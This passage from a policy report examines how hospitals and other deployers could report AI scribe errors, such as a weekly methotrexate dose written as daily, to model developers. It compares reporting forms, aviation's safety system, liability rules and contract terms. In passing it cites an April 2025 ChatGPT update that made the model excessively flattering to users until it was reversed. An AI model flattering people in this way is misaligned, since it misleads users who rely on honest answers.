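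The Joint Commission has since introduced an AI certification that its leaders say suits both major health systems and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Certification may encourage hospitals to set up a reporting process, but it would not by itself give a developer access to the reports.

The guidance also cites CHAI's planned registry as an example of voluntary reporting, but so far the registry has mainly carried information from developers and vendors to potential buyers. They publish model cards there, which describe a product's intended use, test results and limitations. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* lists 36 supporting organisations, including hospital groups and several scribe companies.

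CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said in 2025 that health systems would also use the registry to share how products performed locally, using the same measures everywhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. That would be much more useful to developers. But CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption*, published in August 2026, still describes a registry of model cards and lists continuous monitoring and incident response among the subjects buyers need to ask about separately.

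Radiology has gone further, with the American College of Radiology automatically collecting results from certain AI tools at participating organisations, comparing them, and reporting back to each one. Joyce and colleagues say this can reveal trends sooner than any single organisation could. It also doesn't depend on a radiologist deciding to fill in a form. A similar registry for scribes would need an automatic way to recognise a wrong note, which is harder than collecting the results of a scan.

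| Channel | What it collects | AI failure reports | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRI's Problem Reporting Network | Problems with devices and technology, including AI | Some since August 2026, number not announced | The person who reported; manufacturers, providers and regulators if there is a hazard |
| ECRI's PSO | Safety events of all kinds | An unknown share of more than 8 million reports | Mainly health-care providers, within the limits of privilege |
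| CHAI's registry | Model cards from developers and vendors | None, as CHAI described it in August 2026 | The public |
| Radiology registry | Results from certain AI tools | Collects performance data instead | Participating organisations |

### One form for many recipients

A hospital that wants to report a failure directly to the developer has to find the right form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

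The 12 systems differ in what they accept and how much information they collect. The table compares six of them with FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' own system.

| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | No | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents | No | 12–15 |
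| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 7 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a security project | All incidents | No | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 17–30 |

Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Two are in the table, and the third is CERT, a centre that coordinates repairs to insecure software. Nine systems allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

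The weekly-dose error does not fit most of the developers' forms well. Security specialists use "vulnerability" mainly for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and this error involved no attack on the scribe. A pharmacist could reasonably conclude that a bug bounty is not meant for reporting a wrong dose.

FLARE-AI accepts any flaw and works as follows:

1. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case it directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
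2. It shows only the questions relevant to the earlier answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a user can fill in up to 30.
3. It suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and incident databases.
4. It produces a report in a standard format that computers can read. The user can download the report and stop there, or have FLARE-AI send it to the chosen recipients.

Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, which by default keeps no copy of them. Longpre and colleagues improved its design by watching security researchers report flaws they had found earlier, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

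A hospital could use this form to report a confidential failure if it had already built a made-up case, which it could then send to the scribe vendor and the developer together. It should not attach the real transcript, partly because some of the suggested recipients publish what they receive.

FLARE-AI also depends on the user knowing which model failed. When a report names a model, the system automatically adds its developer to the recipients. If a doctor knows only the name of the scribe, the developer would not be added automatically. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through AI supply chains as a subject for future work. Their experts came from developers, universities, security groups and policy organisations. The organisations listed include no hospital, bank or law firm.

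FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally, so it cannot detect when forty hospitals describe the same error. The developer could detect this if all forty named the right model and sent the developer their reports.

### Adding up individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a system for finding such patterns, called aggregated individual reporting. People who use or are affected by one AI system report their bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts if a pattern appears. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital group, or an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

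One of their examples is very close to the weekly-dose error. A hospital group collects comments from staff who use a scribe, together with the scribe's text and the staff's edits. It might find that the scribe "tends to make errors when medications must be taken on a schedule". The group would then tell the scribe company and advise its own clinicians.

A large hospital group might have enough cases for this, but the forty hospitals in the weekly-dose example have two each. They would need a shared administrator, such as their vendor or ECRI. Like drug regulators, that administrator would receive reports without a denominator. Regulators often deal with this by comparing the share of all reports that concerns a particular side effect.

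Suppose ECRI receives 200 reports about scribes that use the faulty model and 1,000 about scribes that use other models. Wrong dosing frequencies account for 4 of the 200 and 5 of the 1,000. The reporting ratio is

(4 / 200) ÷ (5 / 1,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4

The error is four times as common among reports about the faulty model. That is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence. If the nine reports of the error were spread randomly across the 1,200, four or more would concern that model about one time in twenty. An administrator who checked a hundred kinds of error this way would get several false alarms.

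Four reports is a plausible number. If the hospitals noticed 20 of their 80 errors, as in the earlier calculation, and staff reported one in five of those, ECRI would receive four. If staff reported all 20, the ratio would rise to about 18, and chance would no longer be a credible explanation. The calculation doesn't require a count of notes, but every report must name the model.

The ratio can also mislead. A news story about scribes and methotrexate would prompt more reports about whichever product it named. If a model also made many other kinds of error, reports of those would make the dosing error look less unusual.

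Dai and colleagues write that one bad experience does not necessarily mean the system is faulty, and that their proposal complements incident databases and usage analysis rather than replacing them. In earlier, mostly small studies of user feedback, researchers had trouble interpreting the feedback and acting on it. In their own analysis of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues saw that people were increasingly using it for emotional support, but without real usage data they could not establish how common this was or what had caused it.

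Dai and colleagues' main example of feedback that worked is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users complained online, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. But that fault affected people everywhere and produced funny or alarming posts. They acknowledge that many serious faults affect only a few users and would never go viral. Faults in confidential work are also harder to publicize because the people who see them may not post the evidence.

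### What aviation does differently

People have reported their own mistakes to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and it now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA had started its own programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences.

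A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what happened and gives a name and phone number on a separate strip.
2. Experienced analysts read the report. If they need more detail, they call the person back.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, keeping no record of the name.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details, and NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.
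5. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can correct it.

The strip protects the pilot from a fine or licence suspension if the FAA later finds a violation, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and pilots with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

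ECRI could do for health care what NASA does for aviation. It has no power to punish hospitals, and it already employs people who understand medical technology. It would also need contacts at the developers and staff who could run a failed case on several models. A pilot's report normally names the type of aircraft, so NASA knows which manufacturer to alert, but a report about an AI scribe often doesn't identify the model it uses.

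Anonymizing a hospital incident report would require removing the patient's identity as well as the reporter's, whereas a pilot can describe a missed altitude without mentioning any passenger.

NASA's callback is probably the most useful part to copy, because NASA asks its questions before it erases the reporter's name. The recipient of a blinded report may have nobody to ask. An AI scribe specialist who called the hospital within a few days could find out the model version and the exact time of the draft, and ask staff to save the transcript before anyone deleted it.

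Aviation's immunity would be harder to reproduce. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it controls the punishment. A hospital worries more about patients' lawsuits, which no single agency can waive. A law firm answers to its clients and to state disciplinary bodies, and a bank to several regulators. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider liability protection for hospitals that share information about AI failures, but this would probably require legislation.

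Immunity also gives people little reason to report the most common failures. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude may have broken a rule and wants protection, but a doctor who changes "daily" to "weekly" before signing has done what the hospital asked, so immunity is no reason to stop and fill in a form.

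## What would make deployers report and developers respond?

A hospital that reports a model's failure bears the whole burden of reporting but gets only a small share of the benefit. The developer could gain much more, because one repair improves its product for every customer. But the developer also learns of a defect from the report, and an injured patient's lawyer could later ask what the developer did about it.

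### What a report costs the hospital

Suppose a hospital spends 30 hours reporting the weekly-dose error, at a total cost of $3,000. A pharmacist confirms the two cases, an analyst builds the made-up consultation and a lawyer checks it. Suppose also that each error costs a hospital $500 on average, mostly in staff time, with a small allowance for serious harm.

If the developer repairs the fault, the hospital that reported it saves $1,000 a year and the forty hospitals together save $40,000. If a report has only a one in four chance of leading to a repair, the expected savings fall to $250 for the reporting hospital and $10,000 for the group. The group's savings are still more than three times the $3,000 cost of the report, but the hospital that writes it can expect to lose $2,750 in the first year, so each hospital would do better to wait for another one to report.

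These figures leave out lawsuits. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care* (2024), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that a poor model nobody can explain may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because patients' lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. A good failure report removes that difficulty by showing that the model writes "daily" in 14 of 200 runs, and perhaps why.

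Publicity is another worry. Mello notes that six in ten Americans are uncomfortable with AI in health care and that the media often cover the harm it causes.

An investigation into why the model wrote "daily" may also reveal the hospital's own mistakes, such as giving its doctors only thirty seconds to check each note.

### What a report costs the developer

In many US states, a company that learns of a danger in its product after the sale may have to warn users. If it knew and did nothing, a court may also award higher damages. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, but a cautious lawyer would assume it might. Avoiding reports is a poor defence, though, because a patient can argue that the developer should have known about the danger.

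US law somewhat encourages developers to make repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a patient generally can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective. But the rule often doesn't protect the investigation that led to the repair, so a jury could still see the engineers' messages about the weekly-dose error.

Sorting reports also takes developers a lot of time. If a developer received 1,000 a month and spent an hour on each, it would need six or seven full-time staff. If 50 of those reports revealed a fault in the model, finding each fault would take an average of 20 hours, before any repair. Reports that include the model version, the correct answer and a reproduction would take less time to sort, but they take hospitals the most effort to produce.

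The developer also has a commercial reason to keep its findings private. If it publishes what triggers the error, other developers can easily test their own models and their customers benefit, while the developer that did the work gets bad press.

Neither deployers nor developers are keen to take on routine monitoring. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

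### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

Vendors often use their contracts to put responsibility on the customer. The psychiatrist Erin Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor*, warns colleagues that vendors have already decided, in an agreement the clinician "probably clicked through", which parts of the work are the clinician's responsibility. Such terms can hold up in court. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

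Contracts may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses from certain claims. A vendor that indemnifies the hospital against claims over wrong notes has a strong reason to want early reports. If the hospital indemnifies the vendor, the vendor loses less when its product fails. Harvard's Glenn Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, expects that such agreements and the parties' tendency to blame one another will complicate patients' lawsuits.

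Even an indemnity that protects the deployer can discourage candid failure reports. The party that promises to pay commonly requires prompt notice of a claim and forbids the other party to admit fault, and a hospital's lawyers might read a frank failure report as an admission.

Hospitals have some bargaining power. Mello said in 2024 that many vendors were competing to sell AI tools, and advised hospitals to negotiate licences under which developers bear a fair share of liability. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* similarly tells buyers to ask for help with monitoring, an indemnity, adequate insurance for the developer, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. A large hospital group may get all of these, but a small clinic that accepts standard terms online will probably get none.

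### The American Medical Association's proposal

Doctors ranked a clear liability framework as their top regulatory priority in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, according to HIT Consultant (2026). On 29 October 2026, the AMA released its own framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. In it, the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

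The AMA argues that physicians should not have to safeguard patients against harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws under which physicians who use an AI product as intended would not be liable if it injured a patient. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

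These laws would improve some incentives for reporting. A doctor who is less afraid of a malpractice claim has less reason to correct a note without reporting the error, and an insurer might charge a developer less if it had a good system for handling reports. But the proposed protection doesn't depend on reporting. The division into three groups also leaves a gap for products with longer supply chains, because a scribe vendor and the company that trained its model would still have to settle their shares between them.

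### The rule against silencing users

A contract that treats the product's performance as confidential can deter a hospital from reporting failures, because sending a faulty draft to the model's developer might breach it. For some health software, a federal rule overrides such terms.

The rule, 45 CFR 170.403, reproduced in eCFR's *Communications*, bars a company that makes health software from restricting communication about six subjects: the software's usability, its security, its ability to exchange data with other systems, users' experiences, how people have used it, and the company's business practices in exchanging health information. A wrong note in a scribe's draft is clearly part of a user's experience.

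The protection is strongest for reports of adverse events, hazards and unsafe conditions to government agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations. A company may not restrict those reports even if they contain its confidential information.

The developer of the underlying model is not on that list. A hospital may still write to the developer about the error, but the vendor may restrict disclosure of its intellectual property, anything the hospital learned only in pre-release testing, and parts of the software that users don't see. Those parts probably include the vendor's system prompt and may include the model's name. The hospital could therefore be free to tell the developer that a scribe wrote "daily", but not to share the instructions an engineer would need to reproduce the error.

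The rule also covers few AI suppliers. It protects communications about certified products, according to a fact sheet from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2022), which runs the federal programme that certifies health-record software. The rule doesn't cover a company that sells only an uncertified AI scribe, or a developer that only supplies a model. It is less clear whether it covers an AI feature inside certified record software, because the feature itself may not be certified.

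The rule was in force in August 2026, and its text had not changed since 2020. But ONC has cut back the certification programme. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's year-end moves mark a strategic pivot in federal health IT policy* reports that ONC's proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria, including requirements to provide "model card" information about AI tools. The proposal would also have reduced companies' duties to test products in real use, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's announcement of the final version, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, doesn't mention the rule on communications, so that rule probably survives, though it will apply to fewer companies if fewer products need certification.

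Banks and law firms seem to have no equivalent, and would have to negotiate the same freedom in their contracts.

### Credits, discounts and partnerships

Developers already give some customers benefits in return for data. In 2025, OpenAI offered eligible API customers free daily use if they shared their prompts and the model's answers for possible use in training. Some could get up to a million free tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day on its larger models. Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets an organisation's administrator share staff's sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, for training. The program has been open only to customers of Anthropic's own API, not to those who use Claude through Amazon or Google.

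These programmes suit a software company much better than a hospital or a law firm, which would first need permission from its patients or clients. The reward is also small, since a million free tokens a day, at $5 per million, would be worth about $1,800 a year. There is little public evidence that hospitals, banks or law firms share confidential work this way. Even if they did, the shared traffic would not include their corrections.

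Payment is also a problem for hospitals, because HIPAA generally requires patients' authorisation for a sale of their information. A sale can involve indirect payment, so a discount in exchange for real transcripts might count. Mello observed that vendors often wanted patient data as part of a deal. Hospitals should be especially careful with such offers.

A developer could avoid this problem by paying for invented cases. In the example above, a credit of $2,750 would cover the reporting hospital's expected loss. Developers already pay researchers bug bounties for security flaws, and could do the same for an invented consultation that reliably produces a wrong dose. They would need to pay only for errors they could reproduce, or they would attract many weak reports.

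Research partnerships can provide much richer information. OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits. Through such a partnership, the developer can learn what the clinician did with the model's advice and what happened to the patient. But each partnership needs its own contract and usually approval from an ethics board, and the developer chooses its partners, so a hospital with two puzzling notes a year is unlikely to get one.

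Some incentives for reporting are easy to provide. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that monitoring systems should also share what works, so that health systems can improve as well as correct mistakes. A vendor could send every hospital that reports a failure a summary of similar cases elsewhere and the settings that prevented them. The hospital would then benefit from reporting even if the developer never repaired the model.

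### A model reporting clause

A hospital could put the following terms in its contract with a scribe vendor. The draft combines the protections in section 170.403, the monitoring help NSO recommends, and the distinction between repairing a model and training it. The time limits are suggestions.

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted content | The hospital may send invented cases, error counts, settings and model versions to the vendor and the model's developer. It may send patient information only to a recipient that has accepted HIPAA terms. |
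| Channel | The vendor will provide a secure channel that accepts patient information. It will identify the model and version on request, and forward suspected model faults to the developer within five working days. |
| Acknowledgement | A named person will reply within two working days if the error could cause serious harm, and within ten otherwise. Within 45 days, the vendor will say whether it has reproduced the error and what it believes the cause is. |
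| Evidence | Each party will keep its existing records of the reported case until the investigation ends. |
| Notice of a fix | The vendor will tell the hospital when a repair is available and let it rerun the case. It will warn other affected customers without naming the hospital. |
| Other purposes | Recipients may use the report to investigate, repair and test the fault. They may not use patient information from it for training or marketing, and will delete that information within 90 days of closing the case. |
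| Freedom to report | Nothing in the contract restricts safety reports to regulators, accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations. A report is not an admission of fault. |

The 45 days have a precedent in software security, where CERT normally publishes a flaw 45 days after reporting it to the maker. A wrong answer may take longer to diagnose than a security flaw, but the hospital should at least learn by then whether anyone has looked into it.

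The developer is not a party to the hospital's contract, so the clause works only if the vendor has matching terms with the developer. The vendor may also object to naming the model it uses, since it might want to change suppliers without telling competitors. A reasonable compromise would be for the vendor to give the name in confidence and only for a reported failure.

The ban on using failure reports for other purposes needs to override the rest of the contract, because software companies commonly reserve the right to use customers' "feedback" as they like, and a failure report could easily fall under that term. A bank would add a clause that no failure report may reveal whether a suspicious activity report exists. A law firm would limit its reports to invented or public documents unless the client agreed to more.

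### Should the law protect people who report?

The last row of the clause binds only the hospital and the vendor, so an injured patient's lawyer could still demand the report. Only legislation or an existing legal privilege can prevent that, which is why Joyce and colleagues suggest liability protection for hospitals that share information, and GovAI suggests a trial of legal protection for developers' early reports.

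The case for legal protection is that fear of a lawsuit suppresses information that would prevent later injuries. Without a report, people may never connect the overdose with the scribe, so the patient who has already taken methotrexate every day may be no better off, and other patients would certainly be worse off. Pilots report more freely because a report can protect them from punishment, and doctors might too.

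But legal protection can shield negligence. Suppose a hospital knew for six months that its scribe confused weekly and daily doses, but never warned its doctors. A law that kept the hospital's report out of court could hide the best evidence of what the hospital knew. Cohen points out that patients already struggle to get information about how an AI product works and to prove that it caused their injury. If the law shielded doctors while licences continued to protect developers, as in Alabama, some patients might have nobody to sue.

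The AMA's proposal would partly address this by moving responsibility to companies and requiring them to carry insurance. But it covers only physicians who use a product as intended. A scribe's maker normally intends the doctor to read the draft, so a doctor who signed it unread might get no protection. It is harder to say whether a doctor who read the note carelessly would be covered, and courts could spend years deciding what "as intended" means.

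A narrower law could protect the hospital's report to the developer without protecting the hospital's conduct. The patient could still sue and obtain the medical record, the scribe's logs and the signed note, but could not use the report as evidence. The hospital would qualify for this protection only if it reported promptly, told the patient about any injury and took reasonable steps to prevent another. In the six-month example, the hospital would lose the protection because it had not warned its doctors.

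Unlike a general shield for doctors, such a law would give hospitals a reason to report early. It would do less for developers, who could still face a claim for failing to repair a defect once they learned of it. Developers should probably keep that liability, because with the same protection as hospitals they could collect reports and leave the fault in place.

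## Do developers get enough signal to fix systemic weaknesses?

Developers probably don't get enough information to fix faults that appear only in confidential work. They are much better placed to fix faults that also appear in consumer use or that anyone can reproduce with public documents. The studies below don't measure how many faults developers miss, so this judgement rests on indirect evidence.

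Developers have enough signal when they can detect that a fault recurs across deployers, reproduce it, estimate how often it occurs, and confirm that a fix has worked in real use. Some faults require less. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI could go back to the previous version without estimating how often the problem occurred. The weekly-dose error may have been in every version of the model, in which case the developer would have no good version to go back to and would need to do all four.

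### Evidence that developers lack field information

The US standards institute, NIST, has gathered a wide range of views on this problem. In April and May 2025, it held three workshops for about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants included model developers, deployers and companies that build applications. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers into a list of obstacles, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4.

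One obstacle on the list is an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Participants asked what companies should report up and down the supply chain, and some didn't know where to report a model's behaviour rather than a security flaw. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents. Companies face another legal difficulty besides their privacy commitments to business customers. According to a paper quoted in AI 800-4, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent. Once a system is in use, the correct answers needed to check the model are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

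AI 800-4 is good evidence that people across the industry see a problem, but it doesn't show how often that problem left a fault unrepaired. The workshops took place more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their new monitoring systems for confidential traffic. Those systems look for misuse, so they probably wouldn't have changed the participants' views on ordinary errors.

Developers also publish little about how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose each of 100 kinds of information. The average score for usage data was 25%. Anthropic scored 60%, OpenAI 20% and Google 0%, and none of the 13 published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

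The index measures what companies disclose, and a company may know far more than it publishes. But IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack information from deployers about how intensively customers use their models and for what. This is unsurprising for IBM, which publishes its model's weights, but Writer has the same problem even though it offers its model through an API.

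Under the scoring rules, a developer can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. Writer's 100% score for usage data therefore shows that it was open about what information it has, not that it knows what its customers do.

The index and AI 800-4 are not fully independent evidence. Kevin Klyman co-wrote both, and AI 800-4 cites the index's 2024 edition for the claim that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they learn.

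Estimating an error rate is difficult even with full access to the notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three AI scribes already in use. Repeated searches produced 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each one, and 618 survived. Of these, a physician co-author reviewed 21 and upheld 20, and an independent clinician reviewed 12 and upheld them all. These checks suggest that most of the 618 are real, but they don't measure how many real errors the procedure discarded.

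Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54–86% in other published audits. Fox and colleagues conclude that differences in method alone could produce such a gap. So a developer that received error rates from two scribe vendors couldn't tell which product was worse unless both vendors had counted errors the same way.

The audit also found a kind of error that earlier classifications didn't cover. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly withdrew it, but two products' notes recorded it as care the patient had received. A single consultation is very little evidence, but a developer would want to know about a shared fault like this, and a reporting form with fixed categories might have had no place for it.

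Doctors' general impressions also suggest that several products share some weaknesses. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians and reports that the comments were very similar across vendors. Some physicians praised the accuracy of the notes, while others had serious concerns about it. The products may share faults, or doctors may expect the same things from all of them. Either way, an engineer couldn't reproduce an error from comments like these.

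### What developers can learn without reports

A developer could reasonably reply that it doesn't need hospital reports to find most faults. Its model also serves consumers, who ask about their medicines, contracts and bank accounts. Suppose a chatbot summarises 500,000 medication lists a year that include a weekly drug, and makes the weekly-dose error at the same rate of 1 in 1,000. It would produce 500 wrong summaries, about six times as many as the forty hospitals would see. Where users' settings and the developer's policies allow it, a program could find many of these errors by comparing each list with its summary.

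Developers can also pay experts to judge answers, and use models to extend the experts' work. OpenAI did both in a study with Penda Health, the chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' ratings of patient records with those of two OpenAI models. One of them, GPT-4.1, had already graded well on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health tasks. On the quality of the patient's history, GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician on a five-point scale 87% of the time, compared with 78% between two physicians.

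Expert work is affordable for a large developer. The company behind the AI scribe Hyperscribe had 20 clinicians write scoring criteria for 823 cases, which took 919 hours including training. Their criteria cost about $29.50 a set, or roughly $49,000 for all 1,646 sets, while a model wrote its own for about two cents a set.

A developer can make its tests more realistic by running a new model on users' past requests before release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) describes earlier work that does this to estimate how often known kinds of misbehaviour will occur, and presents its own method for addressing kinds that nobody has seen yet.

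Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, and ten kinds of failure each appear exactly once. A simple estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. Seeing many kinds only once suggests that many more remain unseen. This method comes from a statistical problem about animal species.

Li and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop testing. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable risk of error α. If R is the remaining chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure, and T is the moment when testing stops, the rule guarantees

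Pr(R at time T < ε) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the developer checks the results after every test and stops as soon as they look good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. It can also hold when an automatic grader makes some mistakes, as long as people check some of the grades.

A newer model may fix old faults even if nobody reported them to the developer. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* compares seven versions of Hyperscribe. In the first four, the vendor changed its prompts and the way the software organised information, but the median score stayed at 83–84%. When the vendor switched to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the median rose to about 95%. The model developers' general improvements apparently helped the product more than the vendor's own changes did.

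### Failures the substitutes would miss

These substitutes work well for common faults but much less well for rare ones. Suppose 2% of a hospital's notes concern patients on weekly drugs, so that the weekly-dose error occurs in 1 of every 50,000 notes overall. A developer that drew 10,000 test cases at random from these notes would have about an 18% chance of seeing the error at least once. It could also satisfy Li and colleagues' rule with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and still release a model that makes the error, because the rule limits the total chance of unseen failures but doesn't rule out any particular one.

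The guarantee also requires that the test cases resemble real use, or that the developer knows how they differ and can correct for it. With confidential work, the developer often doesn't know how they differ. Hospitals could help by publishing how many of their notes involve weekly drugs, long drug lists or interpreters, without sharing any of the notes.

The improvement in Hyperscribe's scores has a similar limitation. Each version drafted 8,230 notes, ten for each of the 823 cases. If 2% of those notes involved weekly drugs, the weekly-dose error would have about a 15% chance of appearing even once, and a single wrong note wouldn't move the median. The clinicians also found it hard to turn treatment plans, including medication changes, into scoring criteria. One said the criteria "tended to be very generic".

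Invented cases may be too tidy to contain whatever triggers a fault. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study recognised 86% of the invented cases when asked whether each case was real or invented. A 2025 OpenAI model wrote those cases, and current models may write more convincing ones, but a developer still needs to know what real consultations sound like to imitate them.

| Substitute | What it can find | What it would probably miss |
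|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations | Frequent errors in everyday tasks | Errors that occur only with a hospital's template or a bank's account histories |
| Paid experts | Errors visible in the text they read | A plausible dose that contradicts what the doctor said, if they see only the note |
| Invented benchmark cases | Errors that somebody thought to test | Errors triggered by interruptions or half-finished sentences |
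| Stored conversations | Known errors under realistic conditions | Errors at customers whose text the developer doesn't hold or may not use |
| Newer models | Broad weaknesses | Rare errors that barely affect an average score |

The law firm's misread contract is an exception, because a developer could find that fault by testing its model on public contracts. The fault behind the bank's wrongly cleared alert is harder to find, because few consumers ask a chatbot whether deposits at several branches look like money laundering.

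Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, write that leading models often outperform physicians on benchmarks but that these gains have yet to produce measurable benefits in live care. They think the main bottleneck is now how clinics use the models rather than the models themselves.

### Field information that led to changes

The Penda study shows how much a clinic can learn by watching its staff use a model. Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked clinicians' decisions during visits. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

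From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the benefit.

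Penda found several problems only once clinicians were using the tool. Clinicians complained that it requested tests their clinics didn't offer, so Penda changed the model's instructions. Staff who watched colleagues at work found that the tool often answered too late to be useful, because many clinicians were calling the model at once. Penda rewrote the software so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average. After these changes and a coaching programme, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it.

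Penda could make that comparison because it ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have it and recorded the alerts they would have seen. This "shadow mode" gave it a denominator and a control group. A scribe vendor could test a fix similarly by having the old and new models draft notes for the same visits and showing doctors only one version.

Several arrangements allowed OpenAI's researchers to study patient records:

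- Patients had already signed a general consent form that covered research on data without identifiers. They had done so for 40,745 of the 52,409 eligible visits.
- Penda trained clinicians to keep identifiers out of their notes. Its data team found possible identifiers in only about 5 notes per 10,000 and removed them.
- Penda controlled the clinics and could change the tool itself, working with its records vendor.
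- An ethics committee and several government bodies in Kenya approved the study.
- OpenAI paid for it and recruited the physicians who rated the records.

Other hospitals could copy the consent form and the training more easily than they could match the funding or the 108 physicians. The changes improved Penda's tool, not GPT-4o, so they are better evidence that information from the field helps deployers than that it helps developers fix models.

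A later trial of the same tool found less benefit to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial's review of the tool's advice may be more useful to a developer. Experts examined 1,000 outputs associated with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. A channel that accepted only reports of serious harm would therefore have given OpenAI none of those 42 examples.

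Hyperscribe's vendor also fixed problems in response to feedback. One clinician complained that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The vendor traced such errors to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote those instructions, and switched to a speech recogniser better at telling voices apart. A report to the model's developer would have been of little use, because the vendor could fix the problem itself.

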